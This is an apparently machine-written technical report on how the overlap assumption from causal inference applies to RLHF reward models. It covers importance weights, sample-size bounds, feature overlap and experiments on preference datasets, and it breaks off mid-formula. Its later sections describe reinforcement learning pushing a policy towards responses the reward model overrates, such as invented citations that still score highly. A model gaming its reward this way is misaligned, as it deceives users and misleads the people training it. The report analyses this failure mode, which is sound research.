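# How iterated RLHF, agentic deployment and changing values break the overlap assumption for reward models

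## Reward models, preference labels and the overlap assumption

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on human judgements. People compare a language model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

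People compare a limited set of outputs, and the reward model then scores every output that the policy produces in training, most of which nobody has read. How far those scores can be trusted depends on how the compared outputs relate to the scored ones. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, the required relation is called overlap, or positivity. It holds if every kind of case that the reward model will score had a positive chance of receiving a human label.

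### From a comparison to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The model writes two responses, one recommending cold water and blotting, the other recommending bleach. A rater picks the first. The resulting record contains the prompt $x$, the two responses $y$ and $y'$, and a label $L$, which is 1 if the rater prefers $y$ and 0 if the rater prefers $y'$. Raters can also give numerical ratings or written critiques, but standard pipelines typically use comparisons (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026).

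To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume a formula for how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If one scores 1 point higher, the rater has a 73% chance of picking it, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%.

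The reward model $r_\theta$ is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number. Developers adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r))$ over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. A pair's loss is about 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one and about 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower, so fitting focuses mostly on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

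In the last step the policy $\pi$ writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only stands in for people, and unrestrained training against it leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The optimum has a closed form, which appears in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*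 (2024):

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, a lead of 1 point multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

### Importance weights and KL divergence

The labelled distribution is the distribution of prompts, outputs and raters from which the human judgements came. The target distribution is the distribution of cases the reward model later has to score. The importance weight of a case is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the labelled one.

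For example, the responses to a single prompt might be either plain text or tables. During labelling, 90% of responses were plain text and 10% were tables. After some training, the policy writes each kind half the time. The importance weight is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for plain text and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for tables.

These weights turn an average over one distribution into an average over the other. If raters approve of 60% of plain responses and 80% of tables, approval in the labelled data averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62. Weighting each labelled response gives 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.70, which is the approval the new policy would earn, even though nobody has rated any of its outputs. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses this identity to train language models on ratings of individual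 texts. If $P^R$ is the distribution from which the experimenters drew the rated texts and $P^f$ is the distribution of the model's texts, the expected rating of the model's texts equals the average of $\frac{P^f(X)}{P^R(X)}\,Y$ over the rated texts $X$ and their ratings $Y$.

If the labelled data contained no tables, the weight of a table would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. We could still calculate from the data that plain responses contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to the new policy's approval. Tables could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so the true approval would be between 0.30 and 0.80, and more labels for plain responses would not narrow that range.

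The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the importance weight over target cases. In the example with 10% tables, it is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the target contains a kind of case that the labelled distribution lacks, the divergence is infinite.

The divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one response has a very large weight. If the target gives 1% of its probability to a response that had a one-in-a-million chance during labelling, that response has a weight of 10,000. Yet the divergence between the two distributions is only about 0.08 nats, far below the 0.51 in the harmless-looking example with tables. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that, for a fixed divergence, the largest weight can grow exponentially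 as the response gets rarer under the policy.

The penalty in RLHF is also a KL divergence, with the policy as the target and the reference policy in place of the labelled distribution. But *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reference policy is not necessarily the one that generated the labelled responses. For example, a developer might reuse comparisons between an older model's outputs. The penalty then keeps the policy close to its starting point, which may be far from anything the raters saw.

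### The label as the outcome of a treatment

Each person has two potential outcomes, one with a vaccine and one without, but nobody can observe both because a person either takes the vaccine or doesn't. Researchers call this the fundamental problem of causal inference (Im and Cho, 2023, *Active & Passive Causal Inference*). They get around it by comparing people who took the vaccine with people who did not, which works only under assumptions about how people ended up in each group.

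Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, apply the potential-outcomes framework to reward models. The treatment is the prompt together with the two responses shown to a rater, $(X, Y, Y')$, and the outcome is the label $L$. Each prompt and pair of responses has a potential outcome $L(x; y, y')$, the label the rater would give if shown that pair. The dataset contains these outcomes only for pairs that raters saw, so a reward model that scores new responses is in effect predicting the missing labels. Three assumptions justify this prediction.

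- **Consistency:** $L = L(X; Y, Y')$. The recorded label is the one that the rater would give to the recorded pair. An interface that cut off long responses would break this, since the rater would have judged a different text from the one in the dataset.
- **Unconfoundedness:** $L(x; y, y') \perp (X, Y, Y')$ for all $x, y, y'$. What raters would say about a pair is statistically independent of which pair they received.
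- **Positivity:** $0 < P(X=x, Y=y, Y'=y') < 1$ for all $x, y, y'$. Every combination had some chance of reaching a rater.

Unconfoundedness fails easily when users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their labels could learn that everyone who asks about such topics wants jargon. Conditioning on the kind of user, $C$, fixes this but places a stronger requirement on the data, because positivity must then hold within each group: $0 < P(X=x, Y=y, Y'=y' \mid C=c) < 1$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reserve the word "overlap" for this conditional version, but this report uses it as a synonym for positivity.

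Given the three assumptions, their Proposition 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x;y,y')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y'\big]$$

The left side is the share of raters who would prefer $y$ if everyone saw the pair, and the right side is the share who did prefer it among those who saw it. The proof first uses unconfoundedness to replace the average over all raters with the average over those who received the pair, since receiving it carries no information about their tastes. It then uses consistency to replace the potential label with the recorded one. The first step also requires positivity, because if no rater could have received the pair, there is no group to average over and the right side is undefined.

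Combining the proposition with the Bradley-Terry formula gives the reward itself, up to a point:

$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \sigma^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y']\big)$$

If three raters in four prefer $y$, the difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. The labels determine only such differences. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the data as well as scores of 101.1 and 100, and the added constant can differ between prompts because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. So a response that scores 5 on a question about carpets may not be better than one that scores 3 on a question about tax. This doesn't affect policy training, because a shift that depends only on the prompt multiplies every term of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But it matters to a developer who wants to block every response below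 a fixed score, because comparison labels don't make scores comparable across prompts.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. The Bradley-Terry formula already relaxes positivity somewhat. If some raters compared $y$ with $y'$ and others compared $y'$ with $y''$, adding the two reward differences gives the gap between $y$ and $y''$, even though no rater compared them directly. The result is only as accurate as the formula, which rules out circular preferences, and this method can't place a response that appeared in no comparison.

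### Two requirements with one name

Taken literally, the positivity condition in Proposition 1 requires that every prompt with every pair of responses could have gone to a rater. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning theory is global coverage, which requires a finite bound on the importance weights for every policy. Song and colleagues prove that methods which skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy. They also prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF with a reward model and a KL penalty. Local coverage bounds the weights only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

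The other requirement is relative to a target distribution, and is met if anything that can occur in the target could also have occurred in the labelled distribution. Lin and colleagues write it as a condition on texts: if $P^R(x) = 0$, then $P^f(x) = 0$. Medical statisticians arrived at the same condition while studying treatments. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, call it generalised positivity, and their application to a pill that prevents HIV infection shows why it is easier to meet. To compare a world in which every patient takes the pill with one in which nobody does, researchers need takers and non-takers among patients of every description, and some descriptions include hardly any takers. Researchers can instead ask what would happen if each patient's odds of starting the pill rose by some factor.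 Patients with no chance of starting it would still have none, so the new plan never produces a kind of case that could not have occurred in the data.

The optimum of the RLHF objective has the same structure. It multiplies each reference probability by a positive factor, so a response with probability zero under the reference policy keeps probability zero. In theory, the trained policy can therefore produce only responses that the reference policy could also produce. The responses that raters compared may not cover that same range.

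From here on, overlap means this weaker, relative requirement unless stated otherwise. A developer needs a reward model that is right about the texts the policy will write, not about every string of text. Unlike the strong condition, the weaker one can stop holding without any change to the dataset, because the texts the policy writes can change.

### Structural and practical violations

Suppose doctors never give a drug to children because its licence forbids it. A registry of patients who took the drug will then contain no children, however large it is. This is a structural violation of overlap. If doctors may give the drug to children but rarely do, the violation is practical, and collecting more data can fix it. For example, if one patient in a thousand is a child, a registry of 500 patients has a 61% chance of containing no children, while one of 10,000 will contain about ten.

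*A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) lists "deterministic" and "theoretical" as other names for structural violations, and "stochastic" as another name for practical ones. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives a real example of a structural violation. Under current guidelines, patients who reach hospital more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so hospital records cannot show how such patients would fare on them.

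The same division applies to preference data. If a company sends its raters only English prompts, a Swahili prompt has no chance of getting a label, and collecting more labels under the same rule doesn't change that. An English question about converting insulin doses can get a label but may be missing by chance. If one prompt in 100,000 is such a question, a dataset of 20,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of containing none, while a dataset of two million will contain about twenty. The reward model scores both the Swahili prompt and the insulin question, even if its training data included neither.

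In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) describe structural violations as failures of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would be compatible with more than one answer. Practical violations are failures of estimability, where the answer can be identified in principle but the available sample is not enough to estimate it reliably. Researchers can address a structural violation by narrowing the target population, asking a different question, accepting bounds on the answer, or relying on a statistical model to extrapolate. A larger sample helps only with practical violations. *Effects of projected increases in heat exposure on linguistic development* takes precautions against both kinds. It considers only temperature rises that were plausible given its data, which avoids structural violations, and it caps extreme importance weights, which signal practical violations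 and can make an estimate unstable.

Data alone often cannot show whether a violation is structural or due to chance. In an illustration by Zivich and colleagues, all 15 patients of one type received a treatment. If doctors always treat such patients, the violation is structural. If they leave 1% untreated, a sample of 15 would still contain no untreated patients about 86% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the doctors decide. The distinction is also not always sharp. Hospitals occasionally give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, so the probability is above zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count the violation as structural. For preference data, the developer can at least obtain the equivalent knowledge, because it chose the prompts, the models that answered them and the raters.

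Real RLHF pipelines break overlap in four ways. First, training moves the policy towards responses that the policy used to collect labels seldom or never wrote. Second, developers add tools and environments after labelling, and the system then takes kinds of action that no rater could have judged. Third, agents work through longer episodes than any that people labelled, and small differences between the target and labelled distributions multiply from step to step. Fourth, people's values change after labelling, so they would now judge the same outputs differently, and the old dataset could not have contained these new judgements.

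## Why nonzero probability is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Exponentials are never zero, so every token, and therefore every string, has a positive probability. This suggests that overlap can never fail for text. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the positive probabilities to justify reweighting old comparisons to suit a new policy. Reweighting works only if the old policy could have written everything the new one writes, and they point out that any language model with a softmax output meets this condition.

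If so, the responses in a preference dataset can have practical violations of overlap but never structural ones. The argument doesn't apply to raters, or to prompts such as the Swahili ones in the earlier example. Developers also often sample from only the most likely tokens, such as the top 50, which gives every other token a probability of exactly zero.

Even if every response had a positive probability under the old policy, high importance weights could still cause problems. They arise when the new policy often writes responses that the old one almost never wrote. A low probability is harmless in itself, since almost any particular paragraph is improbable.

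### How many samples a divergence requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, worked out how large a sample has to be when the weights are finite but uneven. Importance sampling is the reweighting from the earlier example with tables and plain text. For $n$ labelled cases $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with importance weights $\rho(X_1), \dots, \rho(X_n)$, it estimates the target average of a function $f$ as

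$$I_n(f) = \frac{f(X_1)\,\rho(X_1) + \dots + f(X_n)\,\rho(X_n)}{n}$$

Let $L$ be the KL divergence between the two distributions, with the target first. The main theorem is that roughly $e^L$ samples are necessary and sufficient, as long as the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average, $L$.

More exactly, let $Y$ be a case from the target distribution. If $n = e^{L+t}$ for some positive $t$, the expected error satisfies

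$$\mathbb{E}\,|I_n(f) - I(f)| \le \|f\|\Big(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P(\log\rho(Y) > L + t/2)}\Big)$$

where $I(f)$ is the true average and $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ over the target. If instead $n = e^{L-t}$, the method fails even for the function that equals 1 everywhere. The true average of that function is 1 and its estimate is just the mean of the sampled weights, but for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1

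$$P(I_n(1) \ge 1-\delta) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P(\log\rho(Y) \le L - t/2)}{1-\delta}$$

The estimate is too low because the sample does not yet include the cases with large weights, which make up most of the target.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives the same exponential requirement from a limit on weighting. Each of $N$ samples starts with weight $1/N$. The most extreme weighting puts all the weight on one sample, which is a KL divergence of $\log N$ nats from equal weights. So if the target is much more than $\log N$ nats from the labelled distribution, no weighting of the samples can approximate it. For a dataset of 20,000 responses, $\log N$ is about 9.9 nats.

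Suppose a policy has diverged by 10 nats from the model that wrote the labelled responses. Estimating an average over the policy's responses requires about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, labelled responses, which is realistic. But raters judge pairs, and as Ackermann and colleagues write out, the weight of a pair is the product of the weights of its two responses. The logarithms therefore add up, so the divergence doubles to 20 nats and the requirement rises to $e^{20}$, or about 490 million comparisons. At one minute each, these would take about 4,000 years of full-time work. A developer could get back to 10 nats by using only comparisons between one new-style response and one old-style response, and linking them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

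Ten nats is also not extreme. Ackermann and colleagues plot the progress of their summarisation policies on a scale that runs to 80 nats, and at 40 nats even single responses would require more than $10^{17}$ samples. In their language-model experiments, they raise the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces a weight of 490 million to 1.02.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. If the logarithms of the weights typically vary by 3 nats around their average, the required sample could be 20 times larger or smaller. Large divergences can also build up from changes that look minor. Suppose a response contains 100 independent choices between two phrasings, and the old policy picked each phrasing half the time while the new one picks the first 70% of the time. No single choice would look odd to a reader, but the total divergence is 8.2 nats, which puts the required sample at roughly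 $e^{8.2}$, or about 3,700 responses.

Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same pair of distributions, in the form of coin flips, to show that a sample can look adequate when it isn't. A common check is to estimate the variance of $I_n(f)$ from the sample and stop when the estimate is small. In their simulation this estimate stayed fairly small all the way to a million draws and gave a false picture of the actual error. They also prove that, for any tolerance, the check will very probably pass by some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. Both the check and $I_n(f)$ fail because the sample lacks the largest weights.

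A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. In the earlier example, a response had a one-in-a-million chance during labelling but makes up 1% of the target. The divergence is only 0.08 nats, so $e^L$ is about 1.1. Sanz-Alonso derives a sharper sample-size requirement from the chi-squared divergence, which is the average importance weight over target cases, minus one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the same average to measure how well a dataset covers a policy. The average here is about 101, but a sample of 101 would almost certainly not include the response. For estimating the share of the target that falls in a rare category, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the relevant divergence is between the target distribution within that category and the labelled distribution, which here means a sample of about a million. An error on 1% of responses barely affects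 an average, but it matters a great deal if those responses contain instructions for mixing bleach with ammonia.

### What a fitted model changes

The theorem covers estimates made by weighting alone. It assumes nothing about $f$ except its overall size, so $f$ could take unrelated values on two responses that differ by a comma. Reward models, however, generalise between similar responses. If raters rejected fifty answers that recommended bleach for wool, a reward model will probably give a low score to a new answer that recommends it in different words. A developer therefore doesn't need 490 million comparisons to train a useful reward model at 20 nats. But with fewer, the developer has to assume that the pattern in the labelled responses continues into the new ones, an assumption that overlap would have made unnecessary.

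How much an assumption of this kind can save is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose that the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ numerical features of a response and $\theta$ gives their unknown importance. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that coverage then depends on the quantity

$$\phi(x,y)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} \phi(x,y), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi\,\phi^\top\big]$$

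where the expectation is over the labelled distribution. The quantity is large when a response combines features in a way that labelled responses rarely did. With well-chosen labelled responses, its maximum is of order $d$. A reward that depends linearly on 100 features thus calls for coverage of 100 directions, however many strings there are.

Suppose truthfulness and politeness are each measured so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, and their correlation in the labelled data is $\rho$. For a response one unit above average on truthfulness and one below on politeness, the quantity is $2/(1-\rho)$. It equals 2 if the features are uncorrelated and 20 if their correlation is 0.9, so the developer needs ten times as many labels to score such a response equally precisely. If the features always rise and fall together, the quantity is infinite, because no labelled response shows which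 of the two the raters cared about. For a response one unit above average on both features, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the quantity from 2 to 1.05.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* notes that feature coverage improves on coverage of individual responses but is specific to linear models. A neural network has no comparable guarantee, and its score for an unfamiliar response could be almost anything. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume in their positive result for RLHF that the learned reward is bounded. Otherwise, the reward for one uncovered response could grow without limit, and the trained policy would end up writing nothing else. They consider unbounded rewards unrealistic, probably rightly, but even a bounded reward can make a response vastly more likely. If rewards lie between −5 and 5 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula for the optimal policy allows a response to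 become up to $e^{20}$ times as likely as before.

### Overlap in many dimensions

Causal estimates usually need strict overlap, which is a stronger condition than nonzero probability. Suppose we mix labelled and target cases in equal numbers. Strict overlap requires each case's probability of having come from the target to lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, for some fixed $\eta$ above zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, no case can be more than nine times as likely under one distribution as under the other.

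D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that this condition becomes very demanding when each case has many measured characteristics. For equal groups, strict overlap implies

$$\mathrm{KL} \le (1-2\eta)\,\Big|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\Big|$$

which is about 1.76 nats for $\eta = 0.1$. The number of characteristics doesn't appear in the bound, but the divergence itself is a sum with one term for each characteristic, measuring how much it reveals about a case's origin beyond what the earlier ones revealed. If we treat each token of a 200-token response as a characteristic, the terms can average at most 0.0088 nats. For a choice between two equally likely words, that is a shift from 50% to about 57%. In a response of 2,000 tokens, the same limit allows a shift to only about 52%.

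A similar result holds for averages. With $p$ independent characteristics, each with a variance of 1, the difference between the two groups' means, averaged across characteristics, can be no more than $2.67/\sqrt{p}$ when $\eta = 0.1$. This is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 characteristics and 0.027 for 10,000. The limit is looser if a few underlying factors drive most of the variation. None of these results depends on sample size, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

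Text has many dimensions, and training can change a policy slightly in all of them. D'Amour and colleagues also prove that under strict overlap no classifier can tell two sources apart with accuracy above $1-\eta$, so a classifier's accuracy puts an upper limit on $\eta$. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 outputs from each of several models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each one. One classifier was 96.8% accurate at distinguishing the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the instruction-tuned version. So $\eta$ can be at most 0.032 for this pair, and some texts must be at least 30 times as likely from one version as from the other. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words in each response, and it stayed above 90% when another model rephrased the responses.

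Other comparisons give lower figures. Sun and colleagues' classifiers got between 63% and 86% right on pairs of Qwen models that differed only in size, and did little better than chance on outputs from one model under different sampling settings. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested classifiers on scientific abstracts polished by different models, including recent models such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports accuracies of around 80% to 90% for pairs of models. Those accuracies still imply that one model is at least four to nine times as likely as the other to produce some texts, even though the original abstract limits how much the models can vary. Neither study compared successive stages of a single RLHF run. The closest comparison is between the base and tuned versions of Qwen, but they differ by all of post-training, so it probably exaggerates the effect of one round. Low accuracy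 wouldn't establish overlap, since a better classifier might still tell the models apart.

### Overlap in the features that raters judge

Many of the features that distinguish a new policy's answers from the old one's may not matter to raters. If the new policy opens its answers with "certainly" where the old one wrote "sure", a classifier can use that to tell them apart, but few raters would change their choice because of it.

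*Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to correct for confounding, lists the meaning of D'Amour and colleagues' result for text as an open problem. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, offer a solution for questions such as whether polite emails get faster replies. The words of an email determine whether it is polite, so given the full text the probability of politeness is always 0 or 1, and overlap fails completely. Gui and Veitch discard the parts of the text that reflect only its tone and keep the parts that also affect the reply, such as its topic. Overlap can then hold for what remains. In practice they reduce each email to two numbers, the predicted outcomes if it were polite and if it were rude. The high-dimensional result doesn't directly apply to them because they assume that a short summary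 of the text is enough. D'Amour and colleagues similarly note that if the outcome depends on the characteristics only through some score, researchers need overlap only in that score.

Overlap can hold for the relevant feature but seem to fail in the text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) shows this with simulated data in which a single hidden variable determined the chance of treatment and overlap held by construction. The simulation then replaced that variable with many sparse stand-ins, much as the words of a document stand in for its topic. As the number of stand-ins grew, the estimated chances of treatment moved towards 0 and 1, and more of them fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. The true effect remained identifiable, but estimates of it became unstable.

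Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this idea to reward models, replacing positivity with two assumptions about features. The first, latent sufficiency, is that there are functions $g^X$ and $g^T$ that extract everything in the text that affects the reward:

$$R(x,y) = R(z^X, z^T), \qquad z^X = g^X(x), \quad z^T = g^T(x,y)$$

Here $z^X$ describes the prompt, such as its topic or the kind of task, and $z^T$ describes the response in light of the prompt, including its accuracy and style. The prompt's features can change which responses are best. For instance, raters may want a summary to be more concise than a story.

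The second assumption, latent positivity, is that a labelled pair could have any combination of values for the features of the prompt and the two responses. Each combination must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, these assumptions give their Proposition 2:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x;y,y')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z'^T = z'^T\big]$$

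By sufficiency, a pair's features determine the chance that raters prefer one response, so pairs with the same features get the same average label. We can therefore predict how raters would label an unseen pair from their labels on pairs with the same features. The rest of the proof follows that of Proposition 1, with latent positivity in place of positivity.

This report calls latent positivity "feature overlap". Like overlap in general, it is relative to a target, so the features of the cases to be scored must also have been possible during labelling. A new policy's wording can therefore change a lot without breaking feature overlap, as long as the policy doesn't produce new combinations of the features that raters care about.

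The saving depends on how many features there are. With one yes-or-no feature of the prompt and two of each response, there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, and a few thousand comparisons could cover them all. With three such features of the prompt and seven of each response, there are 131,072 combinations, more than the number of comparisons in many datasets. The reward model then has to infer some combinations from others again.

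### Two experiments on missing combinations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations are rare. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each response has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label each pair of responses. They then assembled four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly a response's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in following instructions. The reward models consisted of a small network on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3-8B. They were trained only on the texts and the labels, so they had to learn the two features without being given the scores.

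One set of test pairs had the same correlation as the training data. The other contained only conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on conflicting pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

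A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see accuracy fall by 1.7 points as the correlation rose, and would miss the 6.7-point fall on conflicting pairs. When one response is better on both features, a reward model ranks the pair correctly whatever weight it gives to each. The model can learn the right weights only from conflicting pairs, which become rarer as the correlation rises. If the advantages follow a normal distribution, the share of conflicting pairs is $\frac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which falls from 50% to about 14% as the correlation goes from 0 to 0.9. The correlation between the two features in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the column for 0.6 is close to what a developer would get by using the dataset unchanged.

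This is a practical violation of overlap, since conflicting pairs still occur in every training set and more data would eventually supply enough of them. The correlation doesn't explain the whole gap between the two rows. Even without it, the reward model did 4.8 points worse on conflicting pairs, perhaps because the two rewards in each of those pairs tend to be closer together.

The other experiment includes a structural violation. The HH-RLHF dataset has two parts. In one, raters judged the helpfulness of responses to ordinary requests. In the other, they judged the harmlessness of responses to prompts that tried to elicit bad behaviour. Nobody judged responses to ordinary requests for harmlessness or responses to hostile prompts for helpfulness. Other researchers had since added synthetic labels for these mismatched cases, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how many went into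 training. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons, of which between 50% and 100% were matched, meaning that the rater's objective fitted the type of prompt.

They compared three designs. The simple model received the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model turned the text into a shared internal representation, then used a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network that predicted the objective from the shared representation, while training adjusted the representation to make this prediction harder. The three designs' accuracies on mismatched test cases were as follows.

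| Matched cases in training | Simple | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training case was matched, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. They scored between 64% and 68% on matched cases, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

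Better designs helped only while some overlap remained, because they still needed some informative cases to learn from. With 20% of the cases mismatched, the adversarial model did better than the simple model did with 50% mismatched. With no mismatched cases, it did slightly worse than the simple model.

Both experiments used a fixed language model with a small trainable network on top. Larger reward models with fully trained parameters might lose less accuracy, but we can't tell how much less from these results. The labels were also partly or wholly artificial. This was unavoidable because measuring accuracy on cases that nobody had labelled requires creating labels for them.

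### Features that nobody observes

Like the original positivity condition, latent positivity is sufficient but not necessary. The linear model above, for example, requires variation in every direction, which is far less than every combination of features. A correlation of 0.9 makes its estimates less precise, but the model can still be estimated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also mention that data from several environments might identify the relevant features under weaker conditions.

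*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a model can recover the features that affect the reward, up to a reversible relabelling, if the environments differ only in irrelevant features and the reward depends on the relevant ones in the same way in all of them. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) obtains a related result for features shared between several reward functions. It assumes that these functions are linear and that the tasks provide at least as many independent weightings as there are hidden features.

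A developer could create suitable environments, for example by having the same answers rewritten in several styles. Successive rounds of RLHF are not suitable, because training is meant to change the features that raters care about, and the theorem requires those features to stay fixed.

All of these results concern features that nobody observes directly. Developers have no complete list of what raters respond to, so the reward model has to learn the features from the same labels. It may keep an irrelevant feature, such as length or formatting, that happened to accompany good answers. It may also drop a relevant one, in which case sufficiency fails and Proposition 2 no longer applies. A richer description of the text is less likely to omit something relevant, but it is more likely to include something irrelevant and makes overlap harder to satisfy.

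Zhang and Cai propose a partial check for their own setting, in which text affects both a treatment and its outcome. They select a small set of words, predict the treatment and the outcome from them, and test whether the errors in the two predictions are related. Under their assumptions about noise, related errors mean that the selected words leave out something that matters, but unrelated errors don't prove that the words are sufficient. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead suggest changing how developers collect data, by asking raters to explain their choices and generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature.

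Neither approach reliably detects a change in a feature that never varied during labelling. Suppose every citation in the labelled responses was genuine, and raters preferred answers with citations. The reward model would learn to reward citations, but the labels would not train it to tell real ones from invented ones. If the policy later began to invent citations, its responses would still resemble the labelled ones in every feature the reward model had learned. An overlap check on those features would miss the change, and the reward model would score the invented citations highly.

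## How reinforcement learning moves responses away from the labelled ones

If a reward model scores invented citations highly, reinforcement learning will make them more common as soon as the policy happens to write a few. The same goes for any other fault that raises a score. Training therefore moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. This happens even in a single round of RLHF with a fixed set of labels.

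### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

We can think of a reward model's score as the true quality of a response plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring responses then selects partly for quality and partly for error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where the quality $Q$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

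$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[Q] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

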